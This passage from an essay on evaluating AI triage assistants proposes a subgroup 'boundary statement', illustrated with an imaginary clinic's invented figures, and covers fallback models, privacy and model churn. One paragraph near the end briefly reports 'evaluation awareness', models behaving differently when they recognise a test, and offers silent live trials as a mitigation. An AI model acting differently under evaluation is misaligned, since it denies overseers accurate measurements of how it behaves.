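A buyer also needs to know which system produced a result. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. Each section of the Fable 5.1 card identifies the version tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 used the name Mythos instead of Fable in figures in three sections. Anthropic corrected the figures two days after publication and listed the corrections at the front of the card, a practice other developers would do well to copy.

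Anthropic explains on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that when its safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. The rate of this fallback was 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench, so a score on it would reveal little about Fable 5 itself.

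Sending questions on certain topics to a fallback model can create a badly served subgroup. Suppose the main model misses 2.5% of urgent cases and the fallback misses 8%. If 10% of all patients' questions go to the fallback, the overall miss rate is 3.05%. But if safeguards that look for dangerous biology send 60% of the questions from patients with infections to the fallback, the miss rate for those patients is 5.8%. An evaluator who tested only the main model would not detect this difference.

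### An example of a boundary statement

The statement below is for an imaginary clinic, and every figure in it is invented. Patients type messages on the clinic's website, and a general-purpose assistant flags those from people who need to be seen the same day.

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| System | One named model version, with the clinic's instructions of 1 September 2026. Answers from a fallback model are not covered. | Developer and clinic |
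| Setting | Primary-care clinics. Nurses read flagged messages at once and all others within two hours. | Clinic |
| Task | Flag messages from patients who need to be seen the same day. | Clinic |
| Standard | In each group, miss at most 5% of urgent messages and flag at most 20% of the rest. | Clinic |
| Evidence | Past messages from 12 other clinics, one per patient, which two doctors judged without seeing the assistant's answers; six weeks of silent running at this clinic. | Outside evaluator and clinic |
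| Outside the boundary | For groups that the 12-clinic test did not find adequate, the assistant makes no suggestion and a nurse reads the message at once. | Clinic |
| Dates | Messages from 2025 and 2026. Issued on 16 November 2026; void if the system changes. | Outside evaluator |

The results for urgent messages are:

| Patients | Urgent messages | Missed | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
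| Aged 18 to 64, writing in English | 1,200 | 30 (2.5%) | 1.8% to 3.5% | Tested and adequate |
| Aged 65 to 79, writing in English | 600 | 18 (3.0%) | 1.9% to 4.7% | Tested and adequate |
| Aged 80 or over, writing in English | 120 | 4 (3.3%) | 1.3% to 8.3% | Tested, not established |
| Adults writing in Spanish | 500 | 50 (10.0%) | 7.7% to 12.9% | Tested and inadequate |
| This clinic's own adults, writing in English | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 0.4% to 12.9% | Tested, not established |
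| Children, pregnant patients, other languages, relatives writing for a patient | 0 | – | – | Untested |

In each group from the 12 clinics, the assistant flagged 12% to 15% of non-urgent messages, and the whole confidence interval was below the 20% limit. Without this second limit, an assistant could avoid any misses by flagging every message.

Across the 12 clinics, the assistant missed 4.2% of urgent messages, so a developer could give only this average in a brochure and truthfully say that the assistant's miss rate was under the 5% limit.

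The statement does not cover how nurses respond to the flags. Nurses may come to trust the assistant and read unflagged messages less carefully, which a silent trial cannot detect. The local result is also based on too few messages to be conclusive. If the true miss rate at this clinic is 2.5%, about 300 urgent messages would bring the whole interval under 5%. At 40 urgent messages every six weeks, collecting that many would take 45 weeks. The clinic can reasonably start using the assistant for the two adequate groups before then, but only because a nurse reads every message within two hours.

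No single organisation could fill in the whole statement. The developer knows the model version and when the fallback takes over, but not who the clinic's patients are or how long a sick person can safely wait for a nurse. The clinic knows both of those things but rarely has enough patients for a test. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card itself, and an outside evaluator would have less reason to choose messages the model handles well. The developer would still have to record which model answered each message for that evaluator, or the problem with Fable 5 would recur.

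Testing across languages requires even more cooperation, because few clinics or evaluators employ speakers of many languages. Public bodies have begun to share this work. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) brings together participants from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and South Korea to improve how language models are tested across languages. A network like this could write and check the questions once, and clinics everywhere could use the results.

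### Objections

No table can list every group of patients, but any group outside the tested population counts as untested, so the clinic doesn't need a complete list. It can start with groups that are common among its patients, groups it has some reason to expect the assistant to serve badly, and groups for whom a mistake would be especially dangerous.

This doesn't deal with weak groups hidden inside the adequate ones. The 3% miss rate for people aged 65 to 79 could reflect a 30% miss rate among a tenth of them and no misses among the rest. An evaluator can add an estimate for the worst-served tenth, but with 60 messages the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The statement should therefore say that "adequate" means adequate on average for the named group.

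Privacy is a second difficulty. A developer usually doesn't know its users' illnesses or ethnicity, and collecting such details from hundreds of millions of people to break results down by group would be hard to justify. Recruiting volunteers, as Bean and colleagues did, avoids this.

Publishing the results can also expose patients. If a table showed that the assistant had missed the one urgent message from a Hausa speaker over 80, neighbours might work out who that was. The evaluator can withhold counts for small groups without losing much information, because with a 5% limit the assistant can't pass for a group with fewer than 73 urgent messages, even if it misses none. But if only one count is missing, a reader can recover it by subtracting the others from the total, so the evaluator has to withhold a second count or the total as well. The assistant can still clearly fail for a small group,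 for example by missing 10 of 30 urgent messages, and the evaluator should then publish the verdict without the numbers.

False reassurance is harder to answer, because people drop the qualifications when they repeat a result. The 52% failure rate for ChatGPT Health mentioned earlier applied only to emergencies, but RTTNews' *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature* reported that the tool had underestimated the urgency of more than half of all the medical scenarios it received. Losing that qualification made the tool look worse, but it could just as easily make a tool look better, as it would if "adequate for people aged 18 to 79 who write in English" became "works for adults".

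The clinic can make this less dangerous by building the boundary into the software. For example, if the assistant makes no suggestions about messages in Spanish, nobody has to remember that those suggestions are poor. The clinic could also test the statement by giving nurses who have read it a few messages, including one from a woman of 70 and one from a man of 84, and asking whether they would rely on the assistant for each. If many answer wrongly, the statement needs rewriting, even if its figures are accurate.

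A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Running the model silently on live messages gives some protection, because the test cases are ordinary messages.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, the last announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 in early September. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of a sepsis model for 168 days, and a trial of that length begun when Gemini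 3.5 Flash was released would still have been running when 3.8 came out.

Developers document new models partly by referring back to older documents. Google intends its model cards to cover known limitations and may update them as a model changes, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for version 3.6 for details of training data processing, hardware and software. This is sensible for hardware but would be a mistake for test results, because a newer model can be worse at a particular task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, was worse than an older model at stopping when a cancer case lacked the necessary evidence.

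Repeating the test is much quicker than running it the first time, because the doctors' judgments of the 12 clinics' messages do not depend on the model. The evaluator can run a new version on the same messages in a day or so. The evaluator has to keep the messages away from the developer, who might otherwise train on them, and replace some regularly. During the retest, the clinic can stay on the old version for as long as the developer offers it.

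The local trial is the step that takes too long, because the imaginary clinic would need 45 weeks to test each version and the next would always arrive before it finished. Ten similar clinics running the same version silently could collect 300 urgent messages in about four and a half weeks, but the result would be an average across all ten, so poor performance at one clinic might not show.
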